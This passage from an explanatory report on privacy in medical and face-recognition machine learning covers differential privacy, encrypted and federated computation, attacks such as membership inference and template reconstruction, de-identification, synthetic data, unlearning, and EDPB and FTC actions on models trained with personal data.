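| Abdominal CT | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (8) | 92% (0.5) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (7.9) | 84.0% (0.5) |
| MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Patients' speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (7.5) | 88.3% (0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (10) | 43% (3) |

Training with an ε near 10 often reduces accuracy only slightly, but it gives no useful limit on how well membership tests can work. The smaller values that do give a useful limit can reduce accuracy severely. The studies are hard to compare because many don't report δ, the amount of noise or the accounting method.

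How much prediction quality a model loses depends largely on the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the task. With ε = 8, Ziller and colleagues' model for 1.3 million scans kept about 96% of its prediction quality, while their model for 10,000 skin photographs kept 73%. They also trained a model to outline liver tumours on only 131 CT scans, and its score for overlap with the true outline fell from 28% to 3%.

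Developers can reduce the loss by starting from a model already trained on other images, so that it has less to learn from the private data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared five starting points. The table gives the average AUC over their five X-ray collections. The last column is for the sex or age group on which the model performed worst.

| Starting point | No differential privacy | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 1, worst group |
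|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9% | 52.1% | 49.8% |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 84.6% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| Web images without labels | 85.7% | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Other patients' chest X-rays | 87.1% | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| The same X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4% | 77.2% | 69.7% |

Starting from a model trained on other patients' X-rays gave by far the best private model, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover those patients. The version in the last row protects them too, with an ε of 7.93 per X-ray, but scores another 5 points lower. The researchers used a lower learning rate only for the two X-ray starting points, which may explain part of their advantage.

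Training fewer parameters also reduces the performance lost to differential privacy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried this on two collections, starting from the ordinary X-ray model, and it roughly halved the loss in performance. On one collection, the AUC was 92.5% at ε ≤ 1, compared with 94.3% without differential privacy.

### Effects on small groups

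Average accuracy doesn't show how the loss is distributed across patients. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from unusual patients, and the noise obscures patterns that only a few patients share. The limit that protects the 34-year-old, for example, also prevents the model from learning much from his case. Differential privacy may therefore reduce accuracy most for patients from small groups, who also tend to be the most exposed to membership tests.

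In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, predictions were usually least accurate for patients aged 70 and over. For models that started from other patients' X-rays, the average gap between the best and worst age groups grew only from 3.9 to 4.4 points at ε ≤ 1. For models that started from everyday photographs, it shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 points, but only because predictions got much worse for everyone. The worst group's AUC fell by 17.7 points in those models, compared with 5.9 in the ones that started from X-rays. Because a model can have a small gap and still be useless, the researchers recommend reporting the worst group's result alongside the gap.

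They couldn't test for differences by race or ethnicity because the versions of the datasets they used don't record either. Of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, only five examined fairness between groups, and almost none tried to correct unfairness during training.

### Use in practice

Government agencies already publish statistics with differential privacy, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. In medicine, it remains mostly a research method. Ziller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers of medical AI didn't yet use it widely, probably because they feared losing accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested their models only on existing data collections, and say the models would have to be studied in clinical use before deployment.

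## Encrypted, isolated and distributed computation in the cloud

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't stop the company that runs the model from reading the patient details that customers send. Ordinary encryption protects those details in transit and in storage, but a server normally has to decrypt them to compute on them. Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and trusted execution environments each let a server compute on data without revealing it to the server's operator. Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records.

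Suppose the hospital runs its readmission predictor on a cloud company's servers, and a clinic wants a score for a new patient. The clinic wants to hide the patient's details from the cloud company, and the hospital may want to hide the model from the company too.

### Homomorphic encryption

A clinic creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and keeps the secret key. It encrypts the patient's details and sends them to the cloud, where software calculates an encrypted score that the cloud operator can't read. The clinic then decrypts the score. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes this arrangement for a hospital and a diagnostic laboratory. The laboratory never sees the patient's biomarkers and never gives the hospital its model.

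The method works because certain operations on encrypted numbers have the same effect as operations on the originals. In the Paillier scheme, an encrypted number contains a fixed base g raised to the power of the original number, multiplied by a random factor that hides it. Multiplying the encrypted versions of a and b combines g^a and g^b into g^(a+b), so the result is an encryption of a + b. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication. Narasimhan uses CKKS, a fully homomorphic scheme that handles decimals and gives slightly approximate results. The user has to set the maximum number of successive multiplications in advance, and exceeding it requires an extra step that takes a lot of computation.

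Logistic regression suits encrypted computation because it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The clinic can convert the total into a probability after decrypting it. A neural network is much harder to run this way because it needs many multiplications in a row and other operations that the software has to approximate. In *Encrypt What Matters* (2026), one image took 75 minutes to pass through VGG-11, an older image classifier. Encrypting only a small region cut this to about four minutes but left the rest of the image visible to the server.

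Researchers have also run models that read DNA on encrypted data. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, even with help from the client's computer. The client could also see the network's internal values at several stages, which would make the model easier to copy. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports a much faster design for another genomic model. It processes 1,024 tokens in 5 to 24 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds without encryption.

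The clinic has to trust the cloud company to run the right calculation, because basic homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the result is correct. The company can also read the model unless the hospital encrypts it. Even if the company can't see the new patient's details, it may therefore have white-box access to the model and could use that access to attack the training data.

### Secure multi-party computation

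The clinic can instead split each number into random-looking shares and send each share to a server run by a different organisation. Suppose the patient is 78 and has a blood pressure of 150, and part of the model calculates 2 × age + blood pressure. All calculations keep only the last three digits. The clinic picks 412 at random as server A's share of the age and gives server B 666, because 412 + 666 = 1,078, which becomes 78 when only the last three digits are kept.

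| | Age | Blood pressure | 2 × age + blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's share | 412 | 835 | 659 |
| Server B's share | 666 | 315 | 647 |
| Shares added together | 78 | 150 | 306 |

Each server calculates the last column from its own shares and returns the result to the clinic, which adds the two results to get 306. Neither server learns anything about the patient from its own shares. The hospital can split the model's weights in the same way, but the servers must then exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and comparing two hidden numbers takes several rounds.

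Anyone with both servers' shares can read the patient's details, so the operators must not combine them. Using more servers makes collusion harder but slows the calculation. In tests reported in *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks took less than a second to make a prediction with two parties and several seconds with five, excluding network delay.

Language models need much more time and communication to run this way. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems that use multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. They estimate that a model with 70 billion would need minutes to hours for each token, and that setup would require terabytes of communication. Most of the systems also assume that every party follows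 the protocol, and protecting against parties that cheat adds considerable overhead. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had comparable tests, so claims that one system is faster than another need caution.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment uses hardware to prevent the cloud operator from reading a program's data. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Before sending any data, the clinic requests an attestation, a statement that identifies the software running there and is signed with a key from the chip. If the software is the expected version, the clinic encrypts the patient's details so that only the protected program can read them. The program decrypts them, runs the model and returns an encrypted score. The hospital can also load the model encrypted, so the operator sees neither the model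 nor the query, though it can still see when messages arrive and how long they are.

Larger models also need protected graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes a cloud system in which Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine and NVIDIA's H100 protects data during processing. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that protection on an H100 reduced a language model's throughput by 4% to 8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested NVIDIA's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software.

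The clinic now has to trust the chip's maker and the software inside the protected environment. In 2025 university researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a cheap device attached between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks could expose protected data or the keys used for attestation. An attacker who steals an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Intel and AMD don't design these products to withstand physical attacks, but a cloud operator has physical access to its own servers. Isolation protects better against a remote intruder or an ordinary employee than against a determined operator.

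Some companies have built consumer services around isolated hardware. In its 2024 description of Private Cloud Compute, Apple says that its servers delete a user's data after answering a request and that its staff can't read the data. Apple publishes the server software so outsiders can inspect it, and users' devices verify that a server runs a published version before sending it a request. These measures protect the person making the request, but they don't limit what a model's answers reveal about the people in its training data.

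### Why a correct answer still leaks

All three techniques return the same answer as an ordinary service, apart from small rounding errors. An attacker who sends the 34-year-old's record to the predictor under homomorphic encryption gets the same score after decryption as they would without encryption, so the likelihood-ratio attack works just as well.

Encryption can also interfere with other protections. If the cloud company can't read the queries, it can count them but can't tell whether someone is sending thousands of slightly altered versions of one record. Rounding an encrypted score also takes a lot of computation, because it isn't a simple addition or multiplication. A trusted execution environment avoids both problems, since the program inside it can inspect the query and round the score before encrypting it.

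Narasimhan shows that a customer can recover a linear model through encrypted queries. Suppose the laboratory's score is 0.03 × age + 0.5 × previous admissions − 3. A query with both inputs set to 0 returns −3. Changing the age to 1 returns −2.97, which reveals the weight of 0.03, and a third query reveals the other weight. Because the queries are encrypted, the laboratory can't see that it is scoring a patient aged 0. The customer then has white-box access to the model. To protect its training data, a service must therefore combine encryption with a limit on what the model reveals, such as differential privacy.

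### Matching encrypted faces

A face matching service stores embeddings, from which a thief can reconstruct faces. Encrypting the embeddings would prevent this, but the service must still be able to compare them. *CipherFace* (2025) notes that calculating the distance between two embeddings takes both addition and multiplication, so it requires fully homomorphic encryption. *Privacy-preserving Computation in Trustworthy Face Recognition* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods often add a great deal of computation.

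*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by encrypting the enrolled embeddings but not the new one. It also simplifies each embedding. In its main setting, it replaces the 341 largest of the 512 numbers (ignoring signs) with 1 or −1 and the rest with 0. If a new embedding is (1, 0, −1) and an encrypted one is (a, b, c), the similarity is a − c, which can be computed without multiplying encrypted numbers.

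One server stores the encrypted embeddings and calculates encrypted similarities. A second holds the secret key, decrypts the similarities and returns the best match if it passes the threshold. On a desktop processor, searching a million enrolled people took between 0.13 and 0.75 seconds, with faster settings sacrificing more accuracy. An unprotected search took 0.06 seconds, and an earlier encrypted method, HERS, took 49 seconds with full-length embeddings. Even at the fastest setting, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three standard test datasets.

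Someone who steals the encrypted database but not the key can't read the embeddings. However, the first server receives every new face's embedding unencrypted, so IDFace doesn't protect the people being searched for against that server's operator.

The service's answers can also reveal the enrolled embeddings. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, showed how to recover one from nothing but "accepted" and "rejected":

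1. The attacker claims to be the target and submits embeddings of other people's faces until the system accepts one. This takes about 100 attempts if the system wrongly accepts 1% of strangers.
2. Starting from the accepted embedding, the attacker moves in a random direction and uses 20 more attempts to find the point where the answer changes to "rejected".
3. The attacker repeats this in 513 directions. All the points are the same distance from the target's embedding, just as all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, so the attacker can calculate where the centre is.

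The whole attack takes about 10,360 attempts, or 11,260 if the system wrongly accepts only 0.1% of strangers. If the system returns similarity scores, recovering the embedding takes about 513 attempts. Rahimi and colleagues then used a face generator to turn the recovered embeddings into pictures. When they compared the pictures with the original photographs, the same recogniser accepted at least 99% of them. With a different recogniser and a different photograph of the target, the acceptance rate was 34% to 80%.

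The attacker has to submit made-up embeddings directly, perhaps through a compromised camera, because an ordinary camera accepts only faces. Limiting each account to ten attempts a day would make the attack take almost three years.

### Federated learning between hospitals

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own patient records and returns an update, the changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process. The records never leave the hospitals, but the updates depend on them.

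In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, concluded that each could obtain personal data from the other through membership inference or model inversion, though this would be cumbersome. According to IMY's *English Summary*, exchanging what they had learned would therefore count as disclosing personal data. IMY limited this conclusion to the project it had examined. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project was not extended as a result, but that Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning.

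### Recovering records from updates

Sometimes an update contains a training record in an easily readable form. Suppose one layer of a network calculates Wx + b from an input x, where W and b are parameters. For a single record:

gradient for W = δ × x

gradient for b = δ

Here δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If x is (0.2, 0.5) and δ is 3, the server receives (0.6, 1.5) and 3. Dividing the first by the second recovers x. When the update covers many records, it sums their gradients, and this division no longer separates the records.

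For deeper networks, the attacker searches for an image that would produce the same gradient. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates its gradient, and repeatedly changes the image to reduce a cost:

cost = 1 − cos(gradient of the guess, gradient from the hospital) + penalty for unnatural images

This attack, gradient inversion, can recover the actual training image, whereas inverting a finished face classifier produces a general likeness of a person. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that later attacks extended the method to large batches, repeated updates and text.

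Valadi and colleagues tested how well the attack works when the server reads the updates but otherwise follows the rules. They made the attack easier by using one image at a time and telling the attacker its label. Even so, the outcome depended on small design choices. The attack recovered recognisable content from one version of ResNet18, a standard network, but failed on another version of the same size whose internal steps were in a different order.

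They also attacked five modern classifiers using full-size photographs and recovered a partly recognisable image from only one, Swin-T. The attack failed on three object detectors under normal training. The researchers conclude that a server that follows the rules is unlikely to recover images from modern, well-optimised systems. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they searched hard for settings in which the attack would work. They did not test the attack on tabular patient records, like those in the Swedish project, or with a generator trained on similar images. An earlier attack that used extra knowledge of what images look like had recovered full-size photographs from a type of network on which theirs failed.

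A dishonest server can do much better, because it can change the model before sending it out. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated such a server and six participants training a small language model on medical text. The server added a layer like the one in the example above, with 1,000 units designed to separate the contributions of different words. It exactly recovered 31% to 44% of the 32-token sequences from the participants' updates. Larger batches gave little protection. On hospital discharge summaries, increasing the batch from 64 sequences to 256 lowered the success rate from about 42% to 37%.

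This was a worst case with no protections switched on. The extra layer made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital would notice it by comparing the model with a published reference. Parampottupadam and colleagues recommend making such checks mandatory in clinical projects.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the total of the updates without seeing any hospital's own update. One way is for each pair of hospitals to agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the pairs choose 30 for A and B, 12 for B and C, and 5 for A and C:

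- A sends 4 + 30 + 5 = 39.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 12 = −11.
- C sends 1 − 12 − 5 = −16.

The server adds these to get 12, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel out.

Hospitals can also encrypt their updates and have the server add them up without decrypting them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Swedish health records from 660,427 people, divided among four sites. The models predicted whether someone would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. In the table, AUC measures prediction quality, and 0.5 is chance.

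| Training method | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | Training time, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records in one place | 0.67 | 0.67 | 7 seconds |
| Federated | 0.68 | 0.66 | 10.5 hours |
| Federated, encrypted updates | 0.69 | 0.66 | 17.7 hours |
| Federated, differential privacy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 17.4 hours |

Encryption didn't reduce accuracy, and it may have slowed training less than it appears to in the table. Encrypting and decrypting a neural network update took about 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over all 250 rounds, so most of the extra seven hours must have had other causes. The encrypted updates were also larger, at 5.4 MB each for the neural network. Encryption made no meaningful difference to the logistic regression's training time.

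All the sites in this system could decrypt the combined update, so they had to keep their key from the server. Narasimhan describes a stricter method, threshold encryption, which gives each site part of the key and requires every site to take part in decryption. In a demonstration with 235 lymphoma patients in three groups, this method selected the same 39 gene measurements as an analysis of the pooled records. All three "sites" ran on one computer, so the demonstration shows that the calculation works but not how it would perform between real hospitals.

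Secure aggregation offers little protection when only two hospitals take part, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With more hospitals, all but one would have to cooperate to work out the remaining hospital's update. A dishonest server could also try to extract records from the total, though it might not know which hospital they came from. The finished model can leak in the same ways as one trained on pooled records.

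The table compares the techniques by attacker. For the customer column, the attacker uses the service normally and sees only its answers.

| Technique | Cloud operator or central server | Another hospital in the project | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Can't read the query, but may be able to read the model | Not involved | Learns as much about the training data as before |
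| Multi-party computation | Can't read hidden data unless the servers' operators combine their shares | Can't read another hospital's data unless it obtains the other shares | Learns as much as before |
| Trusted execution environment | Can't read the query or a protected model without breaking the isolation | Can't read the data inside the environment | Learns as much as before |
| Encrypted face matching | Can't read stored embeddings without the key | Not involved | May recover an enrolled embedding with enough specially made queries |
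| Federated learning alone | Sees each hospital's update and may recover records | Sees the shared model | Learns about as much as from a model trained on pooled records |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Sees only the combined update | Can work out the other's update if there are only two hospitals | Learns about as much as from a model trained on pooled records |
| Differential privacy during training | Can still read any records or queries it receives unencrypted | Learns only a limited amount about any one record from the model | Learns only a limited amount about any one record |

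## Changing the data before training and deleting it afterwards

Developers can also strip names from records before training, train on artificial records instead of real ones, or delete a person's record and remove its influence from a finished model.

### De-identification

De-identification removes the details that tie a record to a named person. The US health privacy law HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, that hospitals must redact before sharing notes. *De-identification is not enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that redaction by hand is expensive and error-prone, and that software still misses some identifiers.

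Even perfect redaction leaves the symptoms, diagnoses and drugs, because the model has to learn from them. A membership test uses those same details and doesn't need the name. The hospital's readmission records never contained names, but the model still memorised the 34-year-old's record. An attacker who has a patient's original note can remove the same identifiers and send the rest to the model.

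Sarkar and colleagues tested this with discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a de-identified collection of US hospital records. They trained a classifier on 8,066 summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes, then ran a membership test on its scores. The attack had an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) of 0.47. It would be right 73.5% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members.

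The attack was a worst case because it learned to recognise members from the target model's own training and test notes, which only the model's owner can do. Sarkar and colleagues also don't report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so their result doesn't show how confidently anyone could identify a particular patient.

Cutting the notes from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 reduced the advantage to 0.39, but the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Training on half as many full-length notes reduced the advantage to 0.38 and hardly changed the F1 score. This is surprising because smaller training sets usually leak more.

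An earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis found that a membership test worked about equally well whether a model's training notes contained real names or invented ones. They concluded that such tests can't detect the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues conclude from the same result that replacing names doesn't protect against membership tests. Both conclusions are reasonable because they concern different attackers. Replacing names helps against someone who reads a model's output and wants to know which patient it describes. It probably also blocks the most successful attack that Ronaghi and colleagues tried on their model of family-practice notes, in which they prompted the model with a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details. But it doesn't protect against someone who already has a patient's note and wants to know whether the model was trained on it.

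Later tests found much weaker leaks, with AUCs of about 0.55, in two other models trained on de-identified hospital records, Llemr and the one Stibbe and colleagues audited. All three were trained on data without names, so the difference must come from the models, their training or the tests.

### Synthetic data

A developer who uses synthetic data trains a generator on real people's data, uses it to produce artificial records, and trains the final model only on those. The final model can still learn whatever the generator passes on. The artificial records must preserve patterns in the population to be useful, but if the generator has memorised a scan or a face, they may also include a near copy of it.

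Differential privacy can limit this. If the developer trains the generator with an ε of 1 per patient, the same limit applies to the artificial records and to any model trained on them, provided nobody uses the real records again. Without such a limit, protection depends on how closely the artificial records follow the real ones.

Sarkar and colleagues' synthetic notes followed the real ones closely. For each real note, software extracted key phrases and listed them in their original order. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to write a 2,250-word description of a patient containing those phrases. They trained the classifier on these descriptions and tested whether an attacker could recognise the real notes behind them. The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5.

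| Training data (4,033 notes) | F1 score | Attacker's advantage | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 key phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.35 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Synthetic, 500 key phrases | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Synthetic, 250 key phrases | 0.66 | 0.32–0.34 | 0.71–0.72 |

The synthetic notes were nearly as useful as the real ones and leaked nearly as much. That isn't surprising, since each one was close to a paraphrase of one patient's note. A generator that learns from thousands of patients and then invents new ones might protect the real patients better, but this experiment didn't test one.

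### Tracing synthetic faces to their source

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, tested in July 2026 whether a face recogniser reveals which synthetic dataset its developer used. They trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, so strangers from the training dataset should look less alike to the recogniser than strangers from other datasets do. The attack works as follows:

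1. The attacker picks 500 people from a candidate dataset and averages their embeddings.
2. The attacker picks 500 other people from the same dataset and calculates their average cosine similarity to that average embedding.
3. The attacker repeats this for every candidate dataset and looks for one with an unusually low similarity.

The measure of "unusually low" is:

outlier score = 0.6745 × (similarity for this dataset − median for the others) / (typical distance of the others from that median)

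For example, if the other datasets have a median similarity of 0.10 and typically lie 0.02 from it, a dataset with a similarity of 0.02 scores −2.7. In the experiment, the true training dataset had by far the lowest score for all 11 recognisers. The attacker needs a service that returns embeddings and a list of candidate datasets that includes the right one.

The researchers then tried to identify the real photographs behind each synthetic dataset. They ran the same calculation on seven collections of real faces and picked the one with the lowest score. That collection was one of the generator's sources in 6 of 11 cases (54.5%). A random choice would have been right about 16% of the time, so some trace of the real faces may have survived two rounds of training. But seven of the 11 generators had used FFHQ, a collection of Flickr photographs. An attacker who knew how popular FFHQ is could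 have guessed it every time and been right in seven cases, one more than the attack. An attacker who has identified a published synthetic dataset can also look up its source, as the researchers did to check their answers.

None of this shows that any person's face leaked. Knowing that a generator learned from FFHQ doesn't reveal whether a synthetic face resembles anyone in that dataset, or whether the recogniser retained anything about that person. As with the cancer predictor LORIS, identifying a collection is easier than identifying someone in it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest combining their attack with an earlier one that finds real photographs unusually similar to synthetic ones, to trace a deployed recogniser back to real people. They haven't tested this, and they note that the similarity leak is concentrated in a small fraction of images.

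### Removing a record from a finished model

If a patient asks a hospital to delete their record, erasing it from the database does not remove its effect on the parameters of a model already trained on it. The sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the record. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect with less computation.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the training each record affects. The hospital could divide its 10,000 records into ten shards of 1,000, train a separate model on each, and average the ten predictions. It would train each model on five slices of 200 records, added one at a time, and save a copy after each slice. Suppose the 34-year-old's record is in the fourth slice of the seventh shard. To delete it, the hospital reloads the copy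 saved after the third slice and continues training with the 399 other records in the fourth and fifth slices. The other nine models never used his record, so they don't need retraining. Removal is exact in the sense that the result has the same probability distribution as if he had never been in the data.

The saving shrinks when many people request deletion at once, because ten requests spread at random would affect six or seven of the ten shards. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the patients, which tends to reduce accuracy, especially for rare conditions. If one model gives the 34-year-old a score of 0.70 and the other nine give 0.10, the average is 0.16. Averaging therefore protects his privacy, but it also means the predictor learns little from his case.

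Approximate unlearning changes the parameters of the finished model directly. A common method runs training in reverse for the deleted records while continuing normal training on the rest, by minimising:

loss = (average loss on the remaining records) − λ × (average loss on the deleted records)

The weight λ controls the method's strength. Other methods train briefly on the deleted records with random labels, estimate and subtract each record's effect on the parameters, or add noise. All of these methods need much less computation than full retraining for a large network, but they generally don't guarantee that the records' influence is gone.

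### Checking a deletion

A developer can check approximate unlearning by training a few models from scratch without the deleted records and comparing them with the unlearned model. The 34-year-old's score should end up near 0.10, the average for models that never used his record. If the hospital's unlearning lowers his score too far, to 0.001, it will be 4.7 standard deviations below that average on the scale used by the likelihood-ratio attack. An attacker who sees a score that low could work out that the hospital had deleted his record.

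Training the comparison models is the work that unlearning is meant to avoid, so a developer would do it for a sample of test deletions rather than for every request. The developer can also run membership tests on the deleted records, especially the most exposed ones. Some unlearning methods only suppress an answer, and a differently worded prompt can bring it back.

An outsider has even less evidence, because the final parameters don't show how the developer produced them. A regulator would have to inspect the training logs, repeat the training or trust the developer.

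Deleting a patient's records also doesn't remove what a model has learned from everyone else's. That is why most of the patients whose records Jayaraman and Evans deleted were still exposed after retraining.

### How a deletion can expose the deleted person

Someone with access to the model both before and after a deletion can compare the two. Suppose a 50-year-old with an unusual combination of illnesses has an average score of 0.60 in models trained with his record and 0.45 in models trained without it. The deployed model gives him 0.58. Random variation between training runs is large enough to hide this difference. His score is only about 1.14 times as likely if the model was trained with his record as if it was trained without it (the likelihood ratio), so a membership test reveals almost nothing about whether his record was used.

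He then asks the hospital to delete his record, which it does with an approximate method that starts from the existing parameters. His score drops to 0.45, while almost everyone else's changes by less than 0.01. The random differences are the same in both versions and cancel out, so the attacker can tell from the remaining change that his record was in the training data and has since been removed.

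Full retraining with fresh random choices hides a deleted patient better, because it shifts everyone's scores. Deletion methods that need less computation may therefore make the deletion easier to detect. The hospital could combine many deletions into one update, return only labels, or use differential privacy. None of these measures would help if it had already published the original model.

### When EU law treats a model as personal data

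The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so whether it covers a model trained on patient records depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered this question in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case separately.

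For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract the data of any person in its training set from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have the model. A public model may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use.

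A low average risk doesn't appear to be enough, since the conditions apply to each person. The EDPB says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, so a medical model that exposes even a few patients could fail the conditions. A model designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on can't be anonymous. The EDPB's examples include a model that imitates a particular person's voice. A face classifier that names the employees in its training photographs probably belongs in the same group.

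The EDPB lists measures that regulators can consider, including replacing names with pseudonyms, reducing overfitting and, "crucially", using techniques such as differential privacy. It notes that limits on a model's outputs may not reduce the risk from someone with direct access to the model. Developers can also present tests against attribute and membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data, but passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the documentation doesn't support the claim that the model is anonymous, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

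If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A company that deploys another developer's model should check whether a court or regulator has found that the training broke the law.

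The outcome can be different if the developer makes the model anonymous after unlawful training. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect that operation. Regulators can still act against the original training, and the GDPR still covers any new patient's details that someone enters into the model. The opinion doesn't analyse the GDPR's stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health data and face data used for identification.

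The EDPB has since published two relevant drafts, including *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for public comment until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under this draft the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply this to models, a predictor could be anonymous for a clinic that sees only labels but not for the hospital that holds the original records. Chatzitheodorou adds that even if relatives can't access genomic data, someone else might use the relatives' genetic information to identify a person in it.

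The second draft is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026. It advises companies to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data from websites. After collection, they could anonymise or pseudonymise the real data, or replace some or all of it with synthetic data. The EDPB recommends these steps as ways to use less personal data, which is a lower standard than making the finished model anonymous.

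### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required the company Everalbum to delete face recognition models without asking whether they leaked training data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped photographs by the people in them, with face recognition switched on by default. According to the FTC, Everalbum also combined millions of images from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

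The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines, counted from the date of the order:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings of users who had not given express consent | 90 days |
| Any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | 90 days |

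Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC (2021) finalized the settlement in May 2021.

The order covered models built "in whole or in part" with users' data, which avoided the technical difficulties of unlearning. Everalbum couldn't keep a model by removing the users' influence or by showing that nobody could reconstruct a face from it. The EDPB's approach gives more weight to whether personal data remains in the model. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, quotes FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and that earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology. The order bound Everalbum and anyone acting with it, so it may not have reached copies that customers already had.

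The FTC doesn't always require deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of breaching its own privacy policy by giving another company nearly three million users' photographs. The terms the FTC described prohibit OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but don't require anyone to delete a model. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), that company was Clarifai, which had used the photographs to train face recognition models. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

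In April 2026, about twelve years after receiving the data, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photographs, and told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.
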